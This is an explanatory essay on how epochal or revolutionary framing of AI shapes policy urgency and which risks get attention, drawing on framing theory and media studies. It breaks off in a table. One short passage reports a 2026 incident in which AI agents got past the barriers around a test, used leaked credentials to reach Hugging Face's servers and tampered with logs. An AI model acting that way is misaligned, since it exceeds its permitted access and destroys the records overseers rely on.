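# How Describing AI as a Revolution Affects Policy Urgency and Which Risks Get Attention

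## The argument, step by step

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people normally need their minds for, such as writing, planning, recognizing faces or proving theorems. Many company leaders, politicians and journalists describe it as the start of a new era, in which machines either make everyone rich or end human control of the future. Critics think this language pushes governments to act faster, or differently, than the evidence warrants. They also think it draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased hiring software, fraud with cloned voices, lost jobs and chatbots that harm children. Both complaints assume that the language affects laws through a series of steps, and any of those steps could fail.

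People argued over both complaints in one week of September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress then called for action. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," said Johnny Olszewski, a Democratic congressman from Maryland (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

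Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, had by then watched Coxon's CNN interview and disagreed with most of it. Marcus (2026) accepted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already causing harm and that many of its risks were real. But he argued that years of extinction talk had made things worse, because every new warning brought in more venture capital and made the leading companies richer and more powerful.

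Olszewski was talking about how fast Congress should move, and Marcus about what the warnings do for the industry. A person could agree with both and think that Congress should regulate AI quickly for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### The terms

The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make ...". He wrote that a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into another company's computers. One journalist describes a machine slipping out of human control, blames a reckless race to build such machines and suggests a pause. Another describes a burglary by software, blames a careless company and suggests a lawsuit under existing laws. Every detail in both articles can be accurate, but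 each leaves out what the other puts first, and Entman thought that omissions could matter as much as inclusions.

Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between a program with a certain result and a gamble to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the program that was certain to save 200. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the same program, now worded as one in which 400 people die. The dispute over AI is about epochal framing, which presents a technology as a break between historical eras, whether for good or ill.

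Salience is how prominent or important an issue seems at a given time. Someone who has just watched a television interview about extinction will probably mention that danger first if a pollster calls about AI that evening. Repetition and prominent placement raise salience, but Entman pointed out that even one mention in an obscure part of a text can stick if it fits what the reader already believes. People who grew up with the *Terminator* films already know a story about machines that turn on their makers, but no film of that kind has made them familiar with software that wrongly rejects a loan application.

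*AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991), a study of how one disease became a public issue, defines an agenda as a list of issues ranked by importance at one point in time, and distinguishes three. The media agenda ranks issues by news coverage, the public agenda by what citizens say matters when asked, and the policy agenda by what officials work on. The three can differ widely at the same time. In the week of Coxon's post, extinction was a leading news story, while the House of Representatives had four working days left before the election and its Speaker planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers, as Solender reported.

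Agenda-setting is the process by which attention in one arena raises an issue's importance in another. If months of front-page stories about chatbots and teenagers lead more parents to name AI as a top worry, and the parents' worry leads a committee chair to schedule a hearing, agenda-setting has happened twice. McCombs and Shaw first tested the idea on the 1968 US presidential election. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) distinguishes two levels. The first is about which issues get attention, for instance whether AI outranks housing. The second is about which features of an issue get attention, for instance whether people who think about AI think of extinction, jobs or fake videos. Scholars disagree about whether the second level is just framing under another name. The distinction is useful for AI either way, because news coverage could draw more attention to AI as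 a whole while drawing attention away from some AI risks.

Policy urgency is pressure on officials to act soon, whatever the action is. The September warnings gave new force to a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI altogether. A senator who wants data centers built before China builds them is pushing for action just as urgently. So a measure of urgency alone doesn't show whether policy is getting stricter.

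Risk prioritization is the division of attention, money, staff and law among different risks. An agency with ten investigators has to decide how many work on voice-cloning scams and how many test whether a new model can help build a weapon. Lawmakers also have limited staff. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that it would be "a waste" to have committee staff learn about AI in depth when a special AI committee could do that work for them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international forum based in Beijing, proposes matching the type of response to the type of harm. Frequent, fast-spreading harms call for quick containment. Slow ones, such as effects on employment and education, call for monitoring and early adjustment. Harms that might be vast and hard to reverse require testing before release. This avoids ranking every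 risk in a single queue, though the risks still compete for the same people and budgets.

### Four claims

With these terms, the critics' case comes apart into four claims.

1. Journalists and politicians present AI as epochal.
2. This raises AI on the public and policy agendas.
3. The resulting urgency is greater than the evidence supports, or it pushes governments toward the wrong action.
4. Attention to the grand risks crowds out specific ones, meaning that a gain for the first causes a loss of attention or resources for the second.

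The truth of one claim does not settle the next. Claim 1 could be true and claim 2 false if readers ignore the word "revolution" and keep worrying about everyday concerns such as rent. Claim 2 could be true and claim 4 false if dramatic headlines lead Congress to take up AI sooner, including a bill against fake sexual images. Claim 4 could hold even if claim 3 fails. Suppose Hubinger's estimate is right and the alarm is fully justified. A fraud unit might still lose its investigators to work on extinction, and even if that decision was reasonable, it would not help people who lose their savings to voice-cloning scams.

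Claim 3 depends on claim 2 more than the others do, because it concerns urgency produced by the language. BNN Bloomberg noted that Coxon's warning came after AI agents had hacked outside computer systems. If the hacks alarmed Congress, journalists' vocabulary would have little to do with that alarm, whether or not it was excessive.

The dispute has roughly four positions. Critics of hype think that companies sell unreliable products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so they can avoid liability under existing law. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru makes this charge in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Critics of catastrophe talk think that warnings of extinction work as advertising and hide the damage AI does now. Richard Seymour takes this view in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), as does Ball (2026)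 in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Others, including Coxon and Hubinger, think the danger is real and close, so acting quickly is proportionate. A fourth group thinks that concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe reinforce each other, because someone who starts to worry about one AI risk becomes more willing to worry about others, and because measures such as independent testing and incident reports address both.

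Gebru and Marcus each plainly belong in the first two groups. The sharpest disagreement is between the second and fourth groups, which make opposite predictions about the same voters and legislatures.

### What would count as evidence

To test Claim 1, researchers draw a sample of articles or speeches, write a rule for what makes a passage epochal, apply it by hand or with software, and report the share that fits. The sample has to include the business pages and gadget reviews, or the share will come out too high. Entman also warned against giving every word equal weight, since "revolution" in a headline has more effect than "revolution" in a quotation near the end. Even a careful count covers only what journalists and politicians produced, not how anyone interpreted it.

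The AIDS study is a good model for claim 2. Rogers and colleagues followed the issue over 91 months, comparing news coverage with the answers to 1,084 questions in 110 national polls and with yearly federal spending on AIDS research and education. They checked all of these against the number of diagnosed cases, which they called a real-world indicator. A similar study of AI would compare news counts with polls, hearings, bills and budgets. But "AI" covers so many things that no single indicator would be as solid as a case count, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the words from the effect of events. Small experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen people either an epochal article or a plain one about the same facts, so that any difference in their answers afterward comes from the wording. However, these experiments measure what readers think a few minutes later,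 and don't show whether the wording affects what a committee chair schedules.

Describing AI as a revolution might also affect policy without changing public opinion. The scholar Sheila Jasanoff uses the term *sociotechnical imaginaries* for shared pictures of the future that shape what institutions work on, what they fund and how they regulate. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) applies the term to AI risk. If the language works this way, ministries could rewrite their plans while polls stay flat, and the evidence would be in strategy documents and spending records.

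Claim 3 is the hardest to test because it compares the urgency that exists with the urgency that ought to exist. Sometimes other evidence makes that comparison possible. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third while the crime rate was falling, according to research that Weaver and colleagues describe, so it is fair to call that concern inflated. AIDS, by contrast, got too little attention at first. Doctors reported the first cases in 1981, and about four years passed before the disease received major coverage in the United States.

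Some AI harms allow this sort of check, at least roughly, since victims of fraud file complaints and auditors can test hiring software for bias. Extinction doesn't, because there are no past cases to count, and their absence is weak evidence about a technology that changes every few months. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for more evidence served to delay regulation and protect industry. They still want governments to seek evidence, and their first goal for regulation is to make AI risks easier to find, study and debate. Their argument means that a critic who calls the urgency inflated has to support that claim with forecasts, tests of what AI systems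 can do, expert surveys or records of incidents, and not only with the fact that the catastrophe hasn't happened.

The other half of claim 3, about the wrong action, needs different evidence, because a legislature can be too slow overall and still rush the wrong bill. Someone has to read the bills and judge whether they would reduce the harm their sponsors describe.

Testing Claim 4 requires records of what legislators passed, what agencies spent and whom they hired, along with polls that ask about several AI risks at once. The best-known version of the claim is the distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI catastrophe reduces concern about present harms or action on them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, most of them philosophers, restated it as premises and a conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). In their reconstruction, talk of extinction distracts from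 present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer the debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about future AI.

Each part of the argument needs its own support. A critic who cites the investment boom has to show that the boom exists, that warnings of extinction caused it (and not, say, the popularity of ChatGPT), and that the money draws effort away from present harms. The last claim can be false even if the others are true, since extra money could pay for work on both extinction risk and present harms, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. Similarly, if bills about extinction multiply while bills about discrimination disappear, crowding out could be the cause, but the discrimination bills may have disappeared for an unrelated reason, such as a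 change of majority.

The AIDS study gives some reason to expect both effects together. Rogers and colleagues divided the subject into smaller issues, such as civil rights, children with AIDS and biomedical research. They found that these issues rose and fell in turn, each new one competing with the older ones, and that together they kept AIDS in the news for years after 1985. If AI risks behave the same way, a study of a single news week would find them displacing one another, and only a study covering months or years could find that they also keep attention on AI as a whole.

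## What counts as epochal framing

Epochal framing presents a technology as a break with the past, as affecting all of society, and as inevitable. Speakers who use it divide history into a before and an after, which makes past experience seem a poor guide to what comes next. They expect the change to reach work, war, medicine, schools and government, not only one industry. They also treat the technology as coming whatever anyone decides, so that people can only welcome it or prepare for it.

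"Within ten years AI will remake every part of life, and no country can opt out" has all three of these marks, while "AI will help radiologists find tumors earlier" has none. Inevitability concerns the arrival of the technology, so a speaker can be sure that very powerful AI is coming and still think that people will decide whether it goes well.

A statement can have all three marks and still be true. Someone who predicted in 1800 that steam would transform work, cities and war would have been mostly right.

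### Where the idea comes from

In the 1960s many intellectuals expected electronics to end the conflicts of industrial society. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote that the computer promised universal understanding and unity. Zbigniew Brzezinski, a political scientist and later President Carter's national security adviser, thought that earlier revolutions had changed only the surface of society, while the "technetronic" one would change the essence of human life. In *The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution*, Carey and Quirk (1970) replied that Americans had heard such promises before.

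In the revised version of their essay, a chapter of Carey's *Communication as Culture* (1989), Carey and Quirk follow the same hopes from one technology to the next. Before the Civil War, orators praised steam for subduing prejudice and uniting the country. When war, slums and depressions followed, writers moved these hopes to electricity. In the 1930s David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and sold power, promised the valley's people "a new kind of civilization". Carey and Quirk thought that the TVA ended up defending the status quo and that its admirers were too dazzled to look seriously at its failures. Private power companies also presented themselves as builders of a new civilization, so successfully that even the *New Republic*, a liberal magazine, hesitated to criticize them until the Depression.

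Carey and Quirk concluded that electronics was "neither the arrival of apocalypse nor the dispensation of grace". They went too far in adding that technology is nothing more than a means of communication and transport over space. Mosco (2002), in *From Here to Banality*, quotes a Tennessee farmer who told a church meeting in the 1940s that having electricity was the greatest thing on earth after the love of God. Electricity did not bring the promised harmony and local democracy, but it changed how almost everyone lived.

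The sociologist Paul du Gay found a similar habit in management theory, and criticized a popular story in which bureaucracy belongs to the old era and the entrepreneurial corporation to the new one (du Gay, 1994). In *The Tyranny of the Epochal* (2003) he named the habit epochalism, and objected that anyone who splits history in two has already set the terms of the debate. On those terms, a civil servant who defends a slow procedure because it prevents favoritism is on the side of the past. Sociologists do this too. Carrigan (2017), in *Epochal theorising and business bullshit*, quotes Mike Savage's complaint that they have declared that society has entered a globalized, postmodern, neoliberal or informational age, and are always looking for the next one.

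Mosco's 2002 paper previews *The Digital Sublime* (2004), a book about three myths of the early internet: that it would end history, geography and politics. People had made similar claims for older inventions. In 1868 a toastmaster in New York credited Samuel Morse's telegraph with annihilating space and time. The president of General Electric expected radio to bring perpetual peace, and a Washington think tank recommended cable television as a cure for urban riots. Mosco thought each generation forgot the previous one's claims. He also noticed that inventions had their greatest effects after people stopped marveling at them. A single electric light in a shop window drew a crowd in 1880, but electricity had its greatest effects once buildings were wired for it. If AI follows the same course, the strongest claims about a new era could come well before the largest effects.

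Mosco adopted the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead", as IFTF's review of *The Digital Sublime* explains. So refuting a myth isn't enough, and a critic also has to find out what people do because they believe it.

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov accused both sides of the internet debate of epochalism in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In a passage that the blogger HKO reproduces, he described it as the mistaken belief that one is living in truly exceptional times. Pessimists like it too, he wrote, because their warnings matter only if what they warn about is unprecedented. His example was Andrew Keen, who, with little evidence, called the growth of social media the most wrenching cultural change since the Industrial Revolution.

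Morozov thought that epochalism leads people both to accept radical measures they would reject in normal times and to stop resisting changes that look too big to stop. A legislator who believes that AI is remaking the world might rush a bill through or might decide that no bill could help, so more epochal talk does not necessarily increase policy urgency. Morozov also described a circular argument in which people coin a word for the new era and then cite the word as proof that the era is new.

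Reviewers fairly criticized Morozov for overgeneralizing. In *A net skeptic's conservative manifesto*, Thierer wrote that Morozov took the ramblings of a handful of internet evangelists and suggested that such people were everywhere. Bookforum's *There is no such thing as "the Internet"* credited him with debunking shallow myths but said he attacked more careful writers for the same faults. Critics of AI talk can make the same mistake if they rely on a few famous quotations from company leaders, which can't show how common epochal framing is.

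### Hope and catastrophe

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said AI will fix the climate crisis and bring extreme wealth to everybody. Coxon warned that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They disagree about what AI will do, but both expect it to become far more powerful and to affect everyone on earth, in a break so sharp that little in past experience would prepare people for it.

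Long before AI, Mark Twain and Henry Adams answered nineteenth-century praise of technology with visions of disaster. Carey and Quirk thought that the protesters of their own day, who feared the electronic age as much as others celebrated it, told the same story as the celebrants but reversed its ending. Hong (2026), in *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, similarly argues that AI optimists and pessimists share a fantasy that technology moves in a straight, unstoppable line, and that the same small elite promotes both views.

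Not everyone who warns of catastrophe treats AI as unstoppable. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, which makes sense only if governments can stop it. People who want a pause usually describe AI as a break with the past that will affect all of society, but they think it will arrive by default unless an extraordinary effort prevents it. Researchers who study speeches or articles should therefore record each mark separately, since a single yes-or-no label would hide this difference.

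### Hype, progress, races and criti-hype

Hype is exaggeration about how well something works. The writer Gemma Milne, in LSE's *How do we navigate through hype in the media* (2020), describes it as an exaggerated, excited message meant to catch attention, not necessarily to deceive. A company that advertises its résumé-screening software as 99% accurate when the true figure is 80% is hyping its product but making no claim about a new era. A historian who sincerely calls AI the largest change since farming is using epochal framing and may not be exaggerating.

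A progress frame presents a technology as the next step in progress that society is already making. *Communication as Culture* describes an American version, in which every invention from the printing press to the latest computer spreads knowledge and strengthens democracy. A health minister who says that AI will shorten waiting lists, as online booking did, is using this frame. It is as optimistic as much epochal framing, but it doesn't suggest that old rules have stopped working.

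Unlike race framing, epochal framing does not require a rival or a finish line. A senator who wants the United States to produce more chips than China next year is using only race framing. But politicians often combine the two. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that at the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed calling advanced AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it wins.

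Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts the seller's claims. He was criticizing academics and journalists who take a company's picture of extraordinary change and relabel the benefits as risks. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with a favorite example of the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta's advertising technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, and a critic who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray accepts that claim and presents it as a danger. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI doom.

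Jones uses the word differently, for insiders who criticize their own technology to advertise its power, with Coxon and Hubinger as the main examples. Jones complains that journalists repeated their round numbers and seldom asked how the disaster would happen. Jones accepts that AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure is a serious risk, but argues that the constant exaggeration makes people take such risks less seriously.

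Vinsel's sense is more useful because anyone can check whether the critic believed a claim without testing it, while Jones's sense requires a guess about motives. In either sense, the charge of criti-hype works only if the seller's claims are false. If Meta could control minds, the critic would be right to say so.

### Four hard cases

The slogan "AI is the new electricity", which the computer scientist Andrew Ng made popular, clearly implies that AI will affect all of society. Whether it also implies a break with the past depends on how the speaker thinks of electricity. Lilienthal expected electricity to create a new civilization, while engineers know it as a technology that spread slowly, needed safety codes and meters, and became a utility. A researcher would have to read what follows the slogan to classify it.

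"General-purpose technology" is an economics term for a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. The term isn't epochal, because it implies a wide scope without implying a break with the past or an inevitable outcome. An economist can call AI a general-purpose technology and expect it to spread as unevenly as the computer did.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. A safety researcher who uses the word to specify what a test should detect is describing an ability. Trump's use of it at the United Nations was epochal because he treated the technology as certain to arrive and its first owner as the winner of everything. It also came close to Morozov's circular argument, since the new name suggested a new era before anyone had shown that one had begun.

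Hubinger's estimate, "a 10% chance of extinction", is the hardest of the four to classify. By itself, it is a risk estimate with two of the marks, because extinction would be a complete break and would affect everyone. But it leaves a 90% chance that extinction doesn't happen, and people who give such numbers often do so to persuade others to reduce the risk. The phrase gains the third mark when the speaker also assumes that nobody can prevent or delay the technology behind the risk.

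Hong borrows the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for figures that make speculation look like calculation. That is a good reason to ask Hubinger where the 10% estimate came from, but the estimate could be too low as easily as too high.

### When the language is inflated

People who argue over whether AI is the start of an epoch are often arguing about different things. They may disagree about how capable AI is, how fast society will absorb it, or whether the word "epoch" is useful for writing rules. Evidence on one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

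The best-known case against epochal framing is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accepted that AI might matter as much as electricity or the internet, but called those technologies normal too. They expected AI to change society over decades, because companies, hospitals and courts have to reorganize before they benefit much from a new technology. Factories, for example, took decades to rebuild around electric motors. They therefore opposed drastic policies that assume superintelligence is close.

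In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to common misreadings of their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers who had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood the thesis. They compared their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years, and explained why they found it hard to find a middle ground between the two.

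A run of impressive models doesn't refute their thesis, just as one disappointing model doesn't support it. But rapid progress does count against people who dismiss epochal claims because they think AI can't do much. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

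Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance that by 2030 we would have artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Many readers accused him of repeating company leaders' hype, but the abilities he projected for the end of 2026 turned out to be too modest.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey of forecasts for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also close on two tests of software and research work. Where they missed badly, their forecasts were too low, by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a hacking test, and by almost 13 on a test of simple computer use.

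AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public claims about AI. It had settled five by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five is a small number and prominent predictions are not a representative sample, but the one success was about a test of ability, and three of the four failures were about how people work.

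Musk, who made the fourth prediction, has since moved its date. Hendrix's *How to study the phenomenon of tech hype* opens with a clip in which he tells the investor Larry Fink that AI smarter than any human might arrive "by the end of this year" and no later than the next. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that publicly grades its own forecasts, has a more ordinary record. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

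Radiology shows that AI's abilities can advance faster than a profession absorbs them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that machines would completely outperform radiologists within five years. According to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, he has since admitted that his predictions about the job were wrong, and AI has made radiologists more productive without eliminating them. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have run short of them.

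Slow absorption of AI gives workers and schools time to adapt, but it protects much less against a hacker with a powerful model, who doesn't need hospitals or courts to reorganize first. It also wouldn't slow an AI company that used its own models to speed up its research, which is the most important step in *AI 2027*.

An essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) criticizes governments for repeatedly announcing revolutions in AI, quantum technology, nanotechnology and even cultured meat. It accepts that buzzwords are a permanent part of marketing and research funding, but argues that officials need precise definitions when they regulate safety-critical equipment or account for public money.

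Sinha goes further and argues that mythological language misdirects public concern and derails law. Sinha's example is the 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Journalists described it as a breakout by rogue agents. In plainer words, the agents got past the barriers around a test, used leaked passwords and keys to reach another company's servers, and tampered with logs. This description is no less alarming, but a regulator can respond to each fact in it, for example by requiring stronger barriers or logs that agents can't edit.

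Regulators can also take the pace of progress into account without deciding whether it amounts to a new era. A law that defined dangerous AI by a test score that seemed out of reach in early 2025 might have covered nearly every leading model by late 2026. Lawmakers can plan for this by letting an agency update the threshold.

These distinctions suggest that epochal language is inflated when the action a speaker wants depends on a stronger claim than the evidence supports. To test for this, a reader can write down the specific claim without the reference to an era, and add a date and the action that should follow. The reader can then compare claims about ability with test results and past forecasts, and claims about absorption with sales, staffing and how people work.

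A minister might say that the age of AI has arrived and that the government must therefore replace half its caseworkers within two years. The minister may be right about what AI can do, but the plan depends on whether agencies can absorb the technology, so the minister would need evidence that agencies elsewhere had done so. Another minister might use the same words to ask for mandatory reports when AI agents break into outside systems. The opening claim adds nothing to that request, but the request isn't exaggerated, because such a break-in has already happened.

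The test gives no clear answer for Hubinger's 10%. The forecasting record weakens one objection to that estimate, that powerful AI must be far off, but it can't show how likely such AI would be to kill anyone.

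## How news outlets describe AI

Claim 1 is that journalists and politicians present AI as epochal. Researchers have studied news coverage closely, and their results support only a weak version of the claim. Words like "revolution" are common in articles about generative AI, which produces text and images, and some newspapers write as if AI's arrival were inevitable. But researchers who read whole articles mostly find reports on ordinary products with ordinary faults. When researchers sort articles by risk, extinction appears far less often than job loss, deception and privacy. None of the researchers looked for all three marks of epochal framing (a break with the past, an effect on all of society, and inevitability), so each result tests only part of the claim.

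### Newspapers before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the amount of AI news jumped the following year. To see whether the press was hyping AI before ChatGPT, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. They kept the 208 articles that mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students recorded 40 things about each article, such as whether it stressed benefits or drawbacks and whom it quoted. The students also coded some of the same articles separately to check that they applied the rules consistently. Their agreement was generally above 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

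Vicsek and colleagues called a period hype only if coverage was growing and articles used grand language, such as comparing AI with electricity or fire. By that definition there was no hype, because coverage had fallen after peaking in 2019 and few articles used grand language. This language usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone with a stake in the product. Disappointment was more common. A *Times* article about IBM's Watson, for instance, presented the system as a warning about technological hubris.

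Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The *Journal*, a business paper, was the most positive, with 58% of its articles stressing benefits and 27% stressing costs. The *Times* leaned slightly toward costs, and the *Post* leaned clearly toward them, by 50% to 29%. The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and reporters who used it tended to criticize it.

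This is good evidence about three newspapers in a single quiet year, 2021. Vicsek and colleagues accept that the *Times* and the *Post* may be more critical than most of the press. They also count only hopeful claims as hype, so an article predicting extinction would not have counted. Leaving out such predictions made little difference that year, but they think warnings of doom became more prominent after ChatGPT and that future researchers should include them.

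*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) also covers tabloids. It samples one quality paper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* in the US, the *Guardian* and the *Sun* in the UK, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Bild* in Germany, and the *Tages-Anzeiger* and *Blick* in Switzerland. The sample runs from November 2020 to November 2022, ending two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Eleven trained coders searched 2,594 articles for passages that interpreted AI in some way, found them in 1,588, and assigned each passage to a frame.

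One of the six frames, "boon and bane", is close to epochal framing because it covers predictions of both a new age and extinction, and it made up less than 16% of the passages. The largest frame, at 35.5%, was progress, which presents AI as useful in everyday life or discusses concrete dangers such as misuse. Scientific and technical uncertainty came next at 16%, economic consequences made up 13.1%, and ethics was the least common. Even with four tabloids in the sample, most of the coverage was about what AI could do for people and how well it worked.

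### Newspapers after ChatGPT

In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) found much more dramatic language in British news. The model has four categories that researchers can apply to any new technology: how journalists explain what it is, how new they make it seem, what they say about using it, and how they judge it. Graves-Sandriman applied it to 248 articles about big data (the analysis of very large collections of information) published between 2011 and 2023, and to 240 articles about generative AI from March to December 2023. After closely reading 20 articles from each sample, Graves-Sandriman listed words for each theme and counted the articles that contained them.

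Words from the "Revolutionary" list, such as "transform", "reinvent" and "breakthrough", appeared in 63.8% of the generative AI articles and 32.1% of the big data articles. Graves-Sandriman checked the words in context and removed those that a writer had negated or questioned, or that referred to something else. The remaining matches still include modest claims. Two of the examples are headlines about a "boosted" Alexa and a "supercharged" Google Assistant, which are upgrades to existing products. The sample was also limited to articles with "generative AI" in the headline or opening, from the first full year after ChatGPT, when excitement was high. So 63.8% is probably well above the share of all AI news that presents AI as a revolution.

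Some of this vocabulary is simply how journalists write about new technology, since they also wrote of "the age of big data" and connected it with a Fourth Industrial Revolution. The gap between 32.1% and 63.8% is still large. Reporters may have been more excitable in 2023, or generative AI may really have been the bigger change, and a word count can't show which.

The generative AI articles used revolutionary language and contained more positive than negative words overall, but they discussed concerns considerably more than benefits. The two main concerns were misinformation and a threat to human existence. Headlines often mentioned both risks and rewards, as in the claim that ChatGPT "brings risks along with any rewards".

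The third mark, inevitability, is the main finding of João C. Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen, who studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three papers were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but didn't simply amplify hype. Their coverage kept returning to "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will certainly affect everyone but that its course is still uncertain. All three compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change and described a continuing struggle over it among governments, companies, experts and citizens.

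Magalhães criticized journalists for presenting AI as inevitable, which he argued served the large technology companies. He thought newspapers should have given more space to people who have long called for radical resistance to AI. He accepted that these companies have the power to push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, so the newspapers were describing something real. But a newspaper can be skeptical about every product it reviews and still leave readers thinking that their only choice is how to adapt. Counts of hype would miss this, because a sentence like "schools must prepare for AI" contains no superlatives.

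### Which risks get covered

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) ranked risks by how often news articles reported them. They collected English-language articles published online between January 2022 and October 2024 by national outlets in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that described effects of AI, list the negative effects and sort them into types. They found 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm or risk.

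| Type of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | lost jobs, election deception, weaker journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy violations, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | child abuse material, fake sexual images |
| Existential | 7.2% | extinction, loss of control over AI |
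| Environmental | 1.9% | energy and water use, mining |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several risks. Economic risks appeared in about 25% of the articles, privacy in 13.6% and discrimination in 13%. Existential risk would be an even smaller share of all AI news, since the table leaves out articles that report no harm.

The sorting was imperfect. Two of the researchers had labeled 1,060 harms by hand, and on these the model scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of cases it finds. The researchers therefore kept only the six of their twelve categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases. The figure for existential risk could easily be off by a few points, but it is very unlikely to be off by enough to bring it near the figures for societal risks.

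Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at 9% of articles, and the least in Africa. Outlets on the political right reported it more often than those on the left (9.1% versus 6.8%). Outlets at either political extreme reported more AI risks in general than those in the center.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It uses a different list of risks, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications into seven categories. GPT-4o did much better with this list, scoring 0.90 on 300 harms that the researchers had sorted themselves. The table gives the share of each country's articles that reported each of four categories.

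| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
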